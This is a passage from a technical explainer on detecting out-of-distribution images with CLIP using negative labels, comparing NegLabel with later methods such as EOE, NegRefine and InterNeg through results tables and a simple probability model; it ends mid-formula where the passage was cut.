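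Xu and colleagues found both patterns among known-class images that the negative labels had pushed towards rejection. For a picture of a triceratops, the label "Amauropelta", a genus of ferns that sounds like a dinosaur, scored higher than the correct name. In another case, "genus lepidobotrys", "yellow-banded", "dwarf golden chinkapin" and other negative labels together outweighed the correct name, though none did so alone. Grouping helps with the first kind of error but does little about the second. It also discounts a single strong match when that match is correct, which can happen because an outlier's exact name may be in the dictionary.

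The average FPR95 shows that the trade is worthwhile, at least for carefully chosen labels:

| 10,000 negative labels | One softmax | 100 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Random WordNet words | 34.82% | 34.69% |
| The farthest words | 28.19% | 25.40% |

Using random words as negative labels improves on MCM's 43.93% by about nine points, and choosing words far from the known names and grouping them adds about another nine. Grouping makes almost no difference with random words, perhaps because many of them are close to the known names, so accidental matches occur in most groups instead of a few.

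The number of groups is not critical either. Every setting from 50 to 1,000 groups gave an FPR95 between 25.40% and 25.82%. Averaging ten of the 100 groups, which uses only 1,000 of the 10,000 labels, gave 27.48%, slightly better than putting all 10,000 in one softmax.

At very low temperatures, each group's score is close to 1 if the image is more similar to the best-matching known name than to the group's best-matching negative label, and close to 0 otherwise. The grouped score averages these, so it is roughly the share of groups in which a known name is the best match. At a temperature of 0.001, this score had an FPR95 of 26.86%, only about 1.5 points worse than the default.

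### Results and cost

With the ViT-B/16 encoder, NegLabel averages an FPR95 of 25.40% and an AUROC of 94.21% on the standard ImageNet test. The last two columns compare its FPR95 with those of MCM and the oracle, which has the true outlier names.

| Outlier set | FPR95 | AUROC | Points better than MCM | Points worse than the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 1.91% | 99.49% | 30.3 | 0.4 |
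| SUN | 20.53% | 95.49% | 18.3 | 13.4 |
| Places | 35.59% | 91.64% | 10.6 | 10.3 |
| Textures | 43.56% | 90.22% | 14.9 | 18.7 |
| Average | 25.40% | 94.21% | 18.5 | 10.7 |

iNaturalist raises the average a lot, because a general word list does almost as well there as the outliers' actual names. Jiang and colleagues point out that ImageNet contains many animals and foods, while the iNaturalist outliers are all plants, so the two sets of names are very different.

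NegLabel also did better than MCM on the same four outlier sets when the known classes were different. With 100 ImageNet classes, the average FPR95 fell from 32.58% with MCM to 12.84% with NegLabel, and with 200 bird species it fell from 7.09% to 0.13%. With 20 ImageNet classes, MCM's average was already low at 2.60%, and NegLabel's was 2.22%.

NegLabel adds little computation. The negative labels' text vectors don't depend on the image, so each image needs only 10,000 more similarities, which take about 1 ms. Selecting the labels takes a few minutes on one graphics card. This selection must be repeated whenever the known classes change, so Jiang and colleagues publish the WordNet lists with their code but no fixed list of negative labels. The negative labels don't change the classification, only the decision to accept or reject the image.

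The following results are for other encoders, all with the same settings. The 336-pixel figures come from Peng and colleagues, and the rest come from Jiang and colleagues.

| Model | Image encoder | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | ResNet50 | 30.70% | 92.97% |
| CLIP | ResNet50x16 | 29.50% | 93.43% |
| CLIP | ViT-B/32 | 27.92% | 93.67% |
| CLIP | ViT-B/16 | 25.40% | 94.21% |
| CLIP | ViT-L/14 | 24.81% | 94.47% |
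| CLIP | ViT-L/14, 336-pixel images | 23.80% | 94.77% |
| AltCLIP (CLIP with a different text encoder) | ViT-L/14 | 23.63% | 94.60% |
| GroupViT | GroupViT | 33.10% | 91.72% |
| ALIGN | EfficientNet-B7 | 39.66% | 90.76% |

Even with ResNet50, the weakest CLIP encoder here, NegLabel does better than MCM with ViT-L/14, which had an FPR95 of 38.17%. A larger encoder helps much less than the negative labels do. NegLabel does poorly with ALIGN, a similar model from Google, with an FPR95 of 61.01% on Places. The ablations all used CLIP, so ALIGN might do better with a temperature or prompt template chosen for it.

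Later methods have improved on these 2024 results. Peng and colleagues reached 22.37% with the same encoder and corpus by correcting for words that actually belong to the known classes. Xu and colleagues reached 14.04% with their full method, which also learns from the test images. The ungrouped score is still in use, and Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) applied it at a temperature of 0.01 to eight vision-language models in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*.

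### "The nice ..." and "A photo of a ..."

The template looks like a minor detail, but it has a larger effect than the percentile or the grouping.

| Template | FPR95, average | FPR95, Textures | AUROC, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A dark photo of a ..." | 54.00% | 86.91% | 86.50% |
| "A photo of a ..." | 36.78% | 72.11% | 91.34% |
| "A good photo of a ..." | 32.65% | 61.90% | 92.33% |
| The name alone | 28.34% | 59.34% | 93.65% |
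| "The nice ..." | 25.40% | 43.56% | 94.21% |

With the ordinary prompt "A photo of a ...", NegLabel's 18.5-point lead over MCM shrinks by 11.4 points, and on Textures its FPR95 is worse than MCM's 58.50%.

Jiang and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that neutral filler such as "photo of a" makes all the text vectors more alike, which leaves smaller differences for the selection to use. This fits the good result for the bare name. They also suggest that positive words make outliers less similar to the known names, while words like "dark" and "blurry" do the opposite. This fits the individual outlier sets less well, because the bare name has a lower FPR95 than "The nice ..." on SUN and Places. The advantage of "nice" over the bare name comes entirely from Textures, whose classes have names like "striped" and "dotted", so the effect may have more to do with how CLIP encodes adjectives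 than with positive wording.

The comparisons of templates, temperatures, percentiles and group numbers all use the same four outlier sets as the main result. A user with new known classes and no outliers to test on could not discover that "nice" works better than "photo", so 25.40% is somewhat optimistic. The template matters more than most of the other settings, which can change a good deal without much harm. *Conjugated Semantic Pool Improves OOD Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2024) reached 17.51% on the same test with a method that relies less on any one wording. It combines several templates, though most of them still contain "nice" or "good".

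## Why do distant labels help, and when do more of them hurt?

Jiang and colleagues use a simple probability model to explain why NegLabel's distant words help. In the model, adding labels always lowers FPR95, but in their experiments, FPR95 falls at first and then rises as they add more.

### Negative labels as yes/no tests

In the model, a negative label matches an image if their similarity reaches a fixed threshold. Every label matches a random known-class image with probability $p_1$ and a random outlier with probability $p_2$. The model assumes that $p_1 < p_2$, because the selection favours words unlike the known classes. The detector ignores the names of the known classes. It counts how many of the $M$ negative labels match the image and accepts the image if the count is low enough.

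If the labels fire independently, the count follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in $M$ tosses of a biased coin. Its mean is $Mp$ and its variance is $Mp(1-p)$. For large $M$ this is close to a normal distribution, so to accept 95% of known-class images the detector needs a cut-off 1.645 standard deviations above their mean count:

$$k = Mp_1 + 1.645\sqrt{Mp_1(1-p_1)}$$

FPR95 is then the share of outliers whose count falls below $k$:

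$$\text{FPR95} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{k - Mp_2}{\sqrt{Mp_2(1-p_2)}}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)} - \sqrt{M}\,(p_2-p_1)}{\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

Suppose that $p_1 = 0.05$ and $p_2 = 0.10$. With 100 labels, an average of 5 fire on a known-class image and 10 on an outlier. The cut-off is 8.6, and FPR95 is about 32%. With 400 labels the averages are 20 and 40, the cut-off is 27.2, and FPR95 is about 1.6%. The distance between the averages grows in proportion to $M$, while the spread grows only with $\sqrt{M}$. As $M$ increases, the argument of $\Phi$ therefore tends to minus infinity and FPR95 tends to zero. (Jiang and colleagues print plus infinity, which would mean accepting every outlier, but their formula and conclusion are right.)

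The number of labels needed depends heavily on the gap between $p_1$ and $p_2$. Reaching an FPR95 of 5% takes about 290 labels if $p_2$ is 0.10, but about 5,600 if $p_2$ is 0.06.

Real labels don't all fire equally often, so Jiang and colleagues also give a version in which label $i$ has its own probability $p_i$. The count then follows a Poisson binomial distribution, with mean $\sum p_i$ and variance $\sum p_i(1-p_i)$. It still approaches a normal distribution if the labels are independent and their probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. The variance can also be written as

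$$M\big[q(1-q) - v\big]$$

where $q$ is the average of the probabilities and $v$ is their variance. For a given average, unequal probabilities make the spread slightly smaller, so they can't explain why adding labels eventually hurts.

### What happens as the list grows

Jiang and colleagues varied the number of labels on the standard ImageNet test, using either the farthest words or random words from WordNet. They averaged the results for random words over ten runs.

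| Labels | Farthest words, FPR95 | Farthest words, AUROC | Random words, FPR95 | Random words, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.24% | 53.16% | 45.00% | 90.27% |
| 200 | 46.20% | 89.61% | 40.97% | 90.80% |
| 1,000 | 36.14% | 91.60% | 35.69% | 91.67% |
| 2,000 | 30.42% | 93.01% | 34.99% | 91.84% |
| 5,000 | 26.63% | 93.93% | 34.67% | 92.01% |
| 10,000 | 25.40% | 94.21% | 34.69% | 92.01% |
| 20,000 | 26.56% | 93.85% | 34.23% | 92.09% |
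| 50,000 | 31.67% | 92.70% | 34.03% | 92.16% |

The 100 farthest words are almost useless, although 100 random words work reasonably well. Jiang and colleagues explain that the top-ranked words are far from the outliers as well as from the known classes, which in the model means that $p_1$ and $p_2$ are both close to zero. The AUROC is between 53.04% and 53.34% on all four outlier sets, which suggests that most images got practically the same score. If this experiment kept the default 100 groups, each group contained a single label, and a label that matches nothing leaves its group's score at almost exactly 1.

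Adding the next 100 words raises AUROC on iNaturalist from 53.18% to 99.23%. Some of them evidently match plants, so choosing words far from the known names helps only when some of those words describe the outliers.

It is harder to explain with this model why random words help at all. A random word is no more likely to match an outlier than to match a known-class image, so under the model it should not help. Yet with 10,000 random words, NegLabel still does better than MCM. The likely reason is that NegLabel's actual score also uses the known class names. Random words show how well an image matches words in general, and a known-class image usually matches its own class name better than it matches random words.

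Jiang and colleagues also tested the count of matching labels alone. With 10,000 selected labels, a similarity threshold of 0.25 and no known names, it had an AUROC of 78.12% and an FPR95 of 60.97%. They take this as support for the model. The result does show that outliers tend to match more labels, but with the probabilities in the example above, 10,000 independent labels would give an FPR95 of practically zero. The highest similarity to a known name, used alone, had an AUROC of 86.87%. NegLabel's score, which combines both kinds of evidence, reached 93.76% even without grouping.

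### Overlapping labels

Independence is the assumption that fails most clearly. *Conjugated Semantic Pool Improves OOD Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, by Chen, Gao and Xu, gives the example of "smartphone", "mobile phone" and "cellphone". All three match a picture of a phone, so the second and third add almost nothing to the first. Less obvious overlaps have the same effect. For example, a photograph of a forest will probably match many words for trees and landscapes.

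Even a small overlap matters when there are thousands of labels. If the outcomes of any two labels on the same image have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the count becomes

$$Mp(1-p)\big[1 + (M-1)\rho\big]$$

In the formula for FPR95, the $M$ labels then count for only

$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{M}{1+(M-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, and this can never exceed $1/\rho$. With a correlation of only 0.01, 10,000 labels are worth about 99 independent ones. If the counts are still roughly normal, FPR95 in the example stays at about 32% however many labels one adds. The bare count's AUROC of 78.12% is what about 33 independent labels would give with the same $p_1$ and $p_2$.

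This would explain a plateau like the one for random words, where average FPR95 improves by less than a point between 2,000 and 50,000 labels. Extra words mostly make the result depend less on which words are sampled. The standard deviation of FPR95 between runs falls from 2.08 points with 100 words to 0.35 with 5,000.

Peng and colleagues prove a related result for the softmax score. As they draw more negative labels from the same distribution while keeping the labels' total weight fixed, the score converges to a limit that depends only on the average of $e^{s/\tau}$ over that distribution. NegLabel doesn't fix the total weight, so its ungrouped scores keep falling as the list grows, but the ranking of the images converges in the same way.

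### When closer words come in

Overlap can stop the improvement, but it doesn't explain why using more than 10,000 of the farthest words makes detection worse. Chen and colleagues point out that $p_1$ is not constant. NegLabel adds the farthest words first, so a longer list includes words closer to the known classes, which match known-class images more often.

A label can do harm even if it fires more often on outliers than on known-class images. In the earlier example, 400 labels gave an FPR95 of 1.6%. Adding 400 labels that fire on 8% of known-class images and 10% of outliers raises the average counts to 52 and 80, the cut-off to 63.4, and FPR95 to about 2.6%. The new labels widen the gap between the averages, but the noise they add outweighs that benefit.

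Chen and colleagues use this idea to estimate the best length for the list. Let $r$ be the selected fraction of the dictionary. They assume that $p_2$ stays constant, while the average $p_1$ rises from a low value $p_0$ until it equals $p_2$ when the list contains every word. If the rise is linear, the gap is $(1-r)(p_2-p_0)$. For a detector that accepts half of the known-class images, which simplifies the algebra, the argument of $\Phi$ is then proportional to

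$$-\sqrt{r}\,(1-r)$$

This is lowest at $r = 1/3$, or about 23,000 of the 70,000 WordNet words. At that point, the next label's gap is exactly half the average gap of the labels already on the list.

The measured optimum comes earlier. In their run of NegLabel, the average FPR95 was lowest, at 25.55%, with 15% of the dictionary and rose to 33.91% with all of it. Using the whole dictionary gave almost the same result as using 50,000 random words, as expected, because neither involves selecting distant labels. Overlap may be one reason for the early optimum, because it makes the benefit of extra labels grow more slowly than $\sqrt{M}$. The assumption that $p_2$ is constant is also wrong at the far end of the list, where words match neither kind of image.

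The best number of negative labels differs between outlier sets. For iNaturalist, Jiang and colleagues got the lowest FPR95, 1.17%, with 2,000 labels, and it rose to 6.89% with 50,000. On the other three sets, 10,000 labels worked best. The default is therefore a compromise for these outliers, and a user with other known classes has no reason to expect the same number to work best. *ClusterMine* (2025) ran NegLabel with 40,000 labels on a larger CLIP model.

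According to *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection with Outlier Label Exposure*, a large set of raw outlier names can make most known-class images look like outliers, both because some names are near-synonyms of known classes and because having so many names leaves less probability for the known classes. The second effect need not hurt detection, because it can lower the scores without changing their order. For example, if doubling the list doubles the negative labels' total for every image, an ungrouped score of 0.98 falls to 0.96 and one of 0.05 falls to 0.026. A threshold carried over from a shorter list would then be too high, but resetting it on known-class images would correct for this. The same problem, which *TINS* calls the bank-size effect, arises if a detector adds labels while it is running.

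### The choice of corpus

The words available for selection also make a large difference. The table compares corpora on the standard ImageNet test. The results for the 70,000-word WordNet, Wikipedia and the sampled part-of-speech list come from Jiang and colleagues, and the others come from Chen and colleagues. The part-of-speech list is a large collection of English words tagged as nouns, adjectives and so on.

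| Corpus | Candidates | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet 2.0 | 70,000 | 25.40% | 94.21% |
| WordNet 3.0 | 121,000 | 29.19% | 93.53% |
| Part-of-speech list, random sample | 70,000 | 30.59% | 92.84% |
| Part-of-speech list, all nouns and adjectives | 319,000 | 32.12% | 92.71% |
| Wikipedia titles, English | 70,000 | 47.78% | 88.16% |
| Common English words | 17,000 | 48.06% | 89.29% |
| Wikipedia titles, French | 70,000 | 54.65% | 88.46% |

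(Chen and colleagues print averages of 43.02% and 90.50% for the common words, but their results for the four outlier sets average 48.06% and 89.29%.)

Jiang and colleagues are too generous in concluding that negative labels work reasonably well with several corpora and even across languages. Both sets of Wikipedia titles do worse than MCM, which has an FPR95 of 43.93%. On Textures, the English titles give an FPR95 of 86.68%, compared with 58.50% for MCM.

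The common English words fail more selectively. Their FPR95 is 24.22% on SUN and 34.83% on Places, close to the results with WordNet, but 65.43% on iNaturalist, compared with 1.91% for WordNet. Everyday vocabulary presumably has enough words for scenes but too few for plants.

A larger dictionary can fill such gaps, but expanding it beyond WordNet seems to add mostly unhelpful words. Chen and colleagues attribute this to synonyms, which overlap with words already on the list, and to words that rarely match an image. CLIP may not connect abstract terms such as "metaphysics" with any image, and astronomical terms are of little use if the outliers are household objects.

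They also measured the average softmax probability of a single negative label on outlier images, as a rough stand-in for $p_2$. This probability was highest on iNaturalist, followed by SUN, Places and Textures, the same order as NegLabel's results from best to worst. It was more than three times as high on iNaturalist as on Textures. The pattern fits the idea that detection depends on how well the negative labels match the outliers, though four datasets are not much evidence.

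A short list can work well if its words are relevant. *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) uses a language model to suggest outlier names. With 100 names, its average FPR95 was 31.68%, better than NegLabel with 10,000 random words, although the two methods also use different scores. With 300 names and the same weight on them, FPR95 was 31.77%. On Textures, however, the 100 names raised FPR95 from 57.85% without them to 62.16%.

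### What distance cannot guarantee

A useful negative label must match outliers but not known-class images. Selecting distant words is meant to keep $p_1$ low, but it doesn't always succeed. Chen and colleagues show a photograph of a coho, a kind of salmon and a known class, that CLIP matched to the negative label "chum salmon". *NegRefine* (2025) identified 307 of its initial negative labels, or 3.6%, as subcategories of known classes.

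Choosing distant labels does not ensure that $p_2$ is high, and it can exclude the word that describes an outlier. Chen and colleagues examined a Textures image of a waffle. "Waffle" was not among the negative labels, apparently because it is too close to the known class "waffle iron", and the detector accepted the image as a waffle iron.

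## Which names make the best negative labels?

Later methods keep most of NegLabel's procedure but use different names as negative labels, to avoid mistakes like those with the waffle and the coho. The table compares four of these methods with NegLabel on the standard ImageNet test, all using the ViT-B/16 encoder.

| Method | What it changes | FPR95 | AUROC | FPR95 compared with NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
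| NegLabel | | 25.40% | 94.21% | |
| EOE | A language model suggests the names | 30.09% | 92.96% | 4.7 points worse |
| Xu and colleagues, labels only | Distance to images of the known classes | 24.12% | 94.56% | 1.3 points better |
| Peng and colleagues | Typical words, with a correction for false negatives | 22.37% | 94.52% | 3.0 points better |
| Chen and colleagues | Adjectives attached to broad categories | 17.51% | 95.76% | 7.9 points better |

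### Phrases for things without a label

The largest gain comes from labels that aren't in any dictionary. NegLabel uses WordNet's adjectives on their own. In *Conjugated Semantic Pool Improves OOD Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, Chen and colleagues attach each adjective to a broad category drawn at random from these 14: area, creature, environment, item, landscape, object, pattern, place, scene, space, structure, thing, view and vista. This produces labels such as "white creature", "valuable item" and "communal place".

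A detector only has to decide whether an image is known, so a negative label doesn't have to name a specific kind of thing. If the selection has discarded "peacock", a photograph of a white peacock can still match "white creature". Phrases like this join the nouns in the candidate pool, and NegLabel's selection, grouping and score then apply as before. The selection can also discard a phrase, as it might discard "white creature" if cats and butterflies were among the known classes.

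Under the yes/no model, the phrases should match outliers often without duplicating the nouns, and the measurements mostly show that they do. On Textures, a phrase receives on average 11 times as much softmax probability as an ordinary label, and on SUN and Places more than twice as much. On iNaturalist it receives less than a quarter as much. Chen and colleagues attribute this to plants looking too much alike for most of the adjectives to apply. There is little duplication, since only 3.94% of the original labels are closer to a phrase than to any other original label.

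The next table shows the FPR95 for different vocabularies with the same prompts.

| Labels | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 1.40% | 16.63% | 33.90% | 57.62% | 27.39% |
| Nouns and bare adjectives | 1.51% | 16.52% | 32.00% | 47.39% | 24.36% |
| Phrases | 13.94% | 17.58% | 32.43% | 18.74% | 20.67% |
| Nouns and phrases | 1.54% | 13.82% | 29.69% | 25.78% | 17.71% |

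The last row is a single run, while the 17.51% in the first table is an average over ten random pairings of adjectives and categories, with a standard deviation of 0.12 points. NegLabel's own vocabulary consists of nouns and bare adjectives, so combining several templates accounts for only about one point of the gain, and the phrases account for the rest.

More than half of the total improvement over NegLabel comes from Textures. This gain is suspect because Textures consists of patterns, so a label such as "striped pattern" practically names the outlier. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15 random subsets of the 14 categories. FPR95 on Textures is 20.59% to 24.13% for the six subsets that contain "pattern" and 40.74% to 45.73% for the nine that don't. The average FPR95 over all four outlier sets is about 17% to 18% with the word and 21% to 22% without it.

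About half of the 7.9-point gain therefore depends on one word that happens to suit one of the test sets. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of categories matters, and suggest that users pick categories to fit the outliers they roughly expect. That is sensible but assumes some knowledge of the outliers.

Phrases also introduce errors, because they can describe an aspect of an image unrelated to its class. The detector rejected a photograph of a doormat, a known class, because it matched "cursive view" and "frosty view".

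### Labels that fit a known class

*NegRefine*, by Ansari, Wang and Xiong, starts from this enlarged list and removes labels that are likely to match known-class images, including subcategories of known classes. For example, one ImageNet photograph of a daisy has a similarity of 0.319 to "daisy" and 0.348 to the negative label "blue-eyed african daisy". CLIP tends to give specific names higher scores than general ones, so even a wrong subcategory can score higher than the correct class name.

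Proper nouns cause similar errors. A photograph of a beach has a similarity of 0.275 to "beach" and 0.315 to "costa rica", although it was not taken there. Many beach photographs in CLIP's training data probably have captions that include "Costa Rica".

To find these labels, Ansari and colleagues put yes/no questions to a language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct:

1. Is the label a proper noun? If so, delete it.
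2. Otherwise, find the ten known names closest to it in CLIP's text space.
3. Is the label a subcategory of any of those ten? If so, delete it.

This removes 1,749 proper nouns, about a fifth of the list, and 307 subcategories. Losing the proper nouns should do little harm, because an outlier that matches "tobago" will usually also match a general label such as "island". Ansari and colleagues found WordNet's own hierarchy of categories too inconsistent for this job. For example, it puts "african daisy" beside "daisy" instead of under it. The choice of language model hardly matters, as four models gave average FPR95s within 0.22 points of one another.

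Filtering can't help when a negative label correctly describes a known-class image. For example, a photograph of a bee on a flower has a similarity of 0.302 to the known class "bee" and 0.319 to the negative label "tickseed sunflower". *NegRefine* handles this by testing a joint description. The photograph's similarity to "bee and tickseed sunflower" is 0.344, which is higher than for the flower alone and suggests that the bee is there.

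For the five best-matching known names and the five best-matching negative labels $\tilde y_j$, let $t_{ij}$ be the text that joins known name $i$ to negative label $j$. The extra score is

$$S_{\text{joint}}(x) = \max_{i,j}\ \frac{e^{s(x,t_{ij})/\tau}}{e^{s(x,t_{ij})/\tau} + e^{s(x,\tilde y_j)/\tau}}$$

and the final score is NegLabel's score plus twice this one. For the bee, the joint text gains 0.025, so at a temperature of 0.01 this pair contributes $1/(1+e^{-2.5}) \approx 0.92$.

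Adding an irrelevant known name to an outlier's description is expected to lower the similarity or leave it unchanged, but it can also raise it. In one of Ansari and colleagues' own examples, the joint text raises an outlier's similarity by 0.0158, which is still enough for a score of 0.83. Two known-class images in the same comparison gain 0.0479 and 0.0624 and score above 0.99. The outlier is correctly rejected, but it differs from the known-class images only in how much its similarity rises.

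The joint texts also depend on the image. With 1,000 known names and more than 6,000 negative labels, over six million pairs are possible, too many to encode easily in advance. A detector would presumably have to run the text encoder on up to 25 new texts per image. NegLabel avoids this extra encoding.

There is no result for *NegRefine* on the standard ImageNet test, because its authors consider three of the four outlier sets too contaminated. They checked SUN, which Bitterwolf and colleagues had left out, and judged that 26.2% of the images they examined belonged to a known class. They kept iNaturalist and added three cleaner sets:

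- OpenImage-O, 17,632 varied photographs that people had checked by hand;
- NINCO, 5,879 images from 64 classes, checked in the same way;
- Clean, the 2,715 images that passed Bitterwolf and colleagues' inspection of older outlier sets.

| FPR95 | iNaturalist | OpenImage-O | Clean | NINCO | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegLabel | 1.91% | 28.62% | 41.22% | 68.70% | 35.11% |
| Nouns and phrases (Chen and colleagues) | 1.54% | 28.94% | 38.75% | 68.65% | 34.47% |
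| The same, with filtering | 1.28% | 24.93% | 35.37% | 65.93% | 31.88% |
| The same, with the joint score | 1.74% | 26.23% | 35.26% | 63.57% | 31.70% |
| *NegRefine* (both) | 1.47% | 23.85% | 33.18% | 61.96% | 30.12% |

*NegRefine* improves on NegLabel by 5.0 points here, and filtering alone accounts for more than half of that gain. With the joint score, removing the 307 subcategories adds 0.88 points and removing the 1,749 proper nouns adds 0.61, so the few badly placed subcategories do more damage than the many mildly misleading proper nouns.

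In the second row, Chen and colleagues' method leads NegLabel by only 0.6 points, down from 7.9 on the standard test, which fits the suspicion about "pattern". The method's default list, the farthest 15% of the candidates, is also too short for these outliers. With 60% of the candidates, its average FPR95 is 32.98%. *NegRefine* does best with 40%, at 29.71%.

### Asking a language model for outlier classes

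A language model can also supply the labels in the first place. In *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, the source of the method EOE, Cao, Zhong and colleagues ask GPT-3.5 for classes that look like the known ones. They use different prompts for three kinds of outlier:

- For distant outliers, the model first sorts the known classes into broad categories, then lists things that look like those categories but are unrelated to them.
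- For near outliers, it lists a few lookalikes from other domains for each known class, usually three.
- For outliers within one domain, such as unfamiliar birds in a bird classifier, it lists other members of that domain.

The lists don't have to contain the actual outlier classes. In a test with ten known classes, the language model suggested "submarine", and CLIP matched photographs of steam locomotives to that label. The locomotives were outliers, so the match led to the right decision even though the label was wrong.

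EOE doesn't sum the probabilities of all the known names, as NegLabel does. With $K$ known names and $L$ suggested ones, it takes the largest known probability and subtracts a fraction $\beta$ of the largest suggested one:

$$S_{\text{EOE}}(x) = \max_{i\le K}\, p_i(x) \;-\; \beta \max_{K<k\le K+L} p_k(x), \qquad \beta = 0.25$$

The probabilities come from one softmax over all the names at a temperature of 1. Under the approximation used earlier for MCM,

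$$S_{\text{EOE}}(x) \approx \frac{(1-\beta) + s_{\text{known}}^{\max} - \beta\, s_{\text{suggested}}^{\max} - (1-\beta)\,\bar s}{K+L}$$

where $\bar s$ is the image's average similarity to all the names. The best suggested name therefore counts a quarter as much as the best known name. EOE gets away with a temperature of 1 for the same reason as MCM, since both of the matches that matter enter through a maximum.

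On the standard ImageNet test, EOE lowers MCM's FPR95 from 42.77% to 30.09%, which is still worse than NegLabel. Results vary widely by dataset. EOE beats NegLabel on Places (30.16% against 35.59%) and roughly ties with it on SUN. On iNaturalist, EOE's FPR95 is 12.29% against NegLabel's 1.91%, presumably because WordNet has far more plant names than a language model will list when asked for broad lookalikes. On Textures, EOE's 57.53% is almost the same as MCM's result.

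Cao and colleagues also ran their score with the true outlier names, which gives an idea of what better guesses could achieve.

| Known classes and outliers | MCM | EOE | True outlier names |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k, Places | 44.71% | 30.16% | 13.24% |
| ImageNet-1k, Textures | 57.85% | 57.53% | 24.29% |
| Half the bird species, the other half | 83.58% | 74.74% | 61.23% |
| Half the foods, the other half | 43.38% | 37.95% | 11.34% |
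| Half the pet breeds, the other half | 63.92% | 52.55% | 29.17% |

For foods, CLIP mainly lacks the right names and does well once it has them. For birds, it misses most of the outliers even with the correct species names, so a better list would be of limited help. The 13.24% on Places is also well below the 25.32% that Jiang and colleagues' oracle reached there, so their 14.69% average is not a hard limit for this encoder, and the score matters as well as the names.

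Choosing among the three prompts requires some idea of what the outliers will be. Cao and colleagues also tried the prompt for distant outliers on every task, and it still beat MCM in most cases. The method is also limited by what the language model has learned about the known classes. If these classes are too specialised or too new, Cao and colleagues suggest describing them to the model or using MCM instead.

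Suggested names can also be too similar to the known ones. When Cao and colleagues used 20 ImageNet classes as the known classes, they had to delete every suggestion with a text similarity above 0.85 to a known name so that the detector wouldn't reject too many known images. *NegAS* (2026) applies language-model suggestions to object detection, where a system has to locate objects as well as name them.

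### Condensing a long list

Where EOE asks for a short list, *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection with Outlier Label Exposure*, by Ding and Pang, starts with a long and noisy one and compresses it. They leave out the true names of the test outliers, a stricter rule than NegLabel's. The compression has two steps:

1. Fit a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the data as a set of overlapping clusters, to the text vectors of the outlier names. Keep only the centre of each cluster, called a prototype.
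2. Find each prototype's highest similarity to any known name, and discard the prototypes for which this exceeds a chosen percentile.

Averaging should dilute a stray synonym of a known class, because the synonym becomes one of many names in its cluster. But it also dilutes good matches, because an image's dot product with a cluster's centre is the average of its dot products with the names in the cluster. If "iceberg" shares a cluster with "glacier" and "snowfield", a photograph of an iceberg will still score almost as high as it would with "iceberg" alone. In a broad cluster of scenery, the poorly matching names would lower the average much more.

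The second step can leave a gap between the known names and the remaining prototypes, and near outliers are likely to fall into it. Ding and Pang fill the gap with mixtures. They cluster the known names, pick the names farthest from the others within each cluster, and mix each one, $e$, with its nearest prototype $o$:

$$\tilde o = (1-\alpha)\,o + \alpha\, e, \qquad \alpha \text{ drawn uniformly from } (0,\, 0.5)$$

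For example, suppose that $e$ and $o$ have a similarity of 0.5 and are mixed evenly, which is the extreme case. The mixture has a length of about 0.87, so an image's cosine similarity to it is the average of its similarities to $e$ and $o$, divided by 0.87.

| Image | Similarity to the known name | Similarity to the prototype | Similarity to the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near outlier | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
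| Clear known-class image | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Poor known-class image | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

Adding the mixture changes the near outlier's best match from the known name to the mixture. The clear known-class image is still accepted, but the poor one now matches the mixture better than its own name. The mixture therefore catches more outliers but also causes some false rejections. Smaller values of $\alpha$ reduce both effects.

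Ding and Pang add their prototypes to CLIPN, a version of CLIP with a second text encoder trained to represent "no". They report a substantial improvement over CLIPN alone, but that result doesn't show how prototypes compare with NegLabel's 10,000 separate words under the same score.

### Measuring the distance to images

Xu and colleagues choose labels by their distance to images instead of class names, because CLIP's training compares images with texts. Their method, InterNeg, represents each known class $i$ by the average image vector $p_i$ of 16 training images. The distance from the class's own name $e_i$ to that average serves as a yardstick:

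$$d_i^{\text{base}} = 1 - \cos(e_i, p_i)$$

A candidate word $y$ qualifies only if, for every known class, it is farther from the class's average image than the class's own name is. This is a direct test for labels such as "african daisy", and it needs no language model.

Among the words that qualify, Xu and colleagues keep those with the largest total

$$D(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[\big(1-\cos(y, p_i)\big) - d_i^{\text{base}}\Big]$$

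InterNeg's ranking depends only on a word's average distance to the known classes, because the sum of the yardsticks is the same for every word. Only its qualifying test rules out words that are too close to an individual class. NegLabel instead ranks a word by a 5th percentile, which reflects its distance to the nearest known names.

InterNeg uses 2,000 labels by default. NegLabel's FPR95 with that many labels is 30.42%, so choosing labels by image distance may matter more for short lists than the 1.3-point gain suggests.

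InterNeg isn't zero-shot under the definition used here, because it uses 16 images of each known class, or 16,000 for ImageNet-1k. It doesn't train on those images, and Xu and colleagues list it among the zero-shot methods. With four images per class, the full method still beats its closest competitor, but a single image doesn't represent a class well enough.

The full method reaches an FPR95 of 14.04% mostly because of extra negatives that it makes from the test images. With those negatives, choosing labels by text distance instead raises FPR95 only to 14.76%. *DualCnst* (2025) also adds visual cues to the text comparison with names.

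### Correcting for words that are not negative

Peng and colleagues accept that any word list will contain false negatives, meaning words that describe a known class. They try to subtract the effect of these words from the score without identifying them.

Suppose that a share $\pi$ of the dictionary describes known classes. For a given image, let $\bar N$ be the average of $e^{s/\tau}$ over words from the whole dictionary, and $\bar P$ the average over words that describe known classes. The overall average is a mixture of $\bar P$ and the average over true negatives, so the latter must be

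$$\frac{\bar N - \pi \bar P}{1-\pi}$$

If $A$ is the sum of $e^{s/\tau}$ over the known names and $\lambda$ is the total weight given to the negatives, the corrected score is

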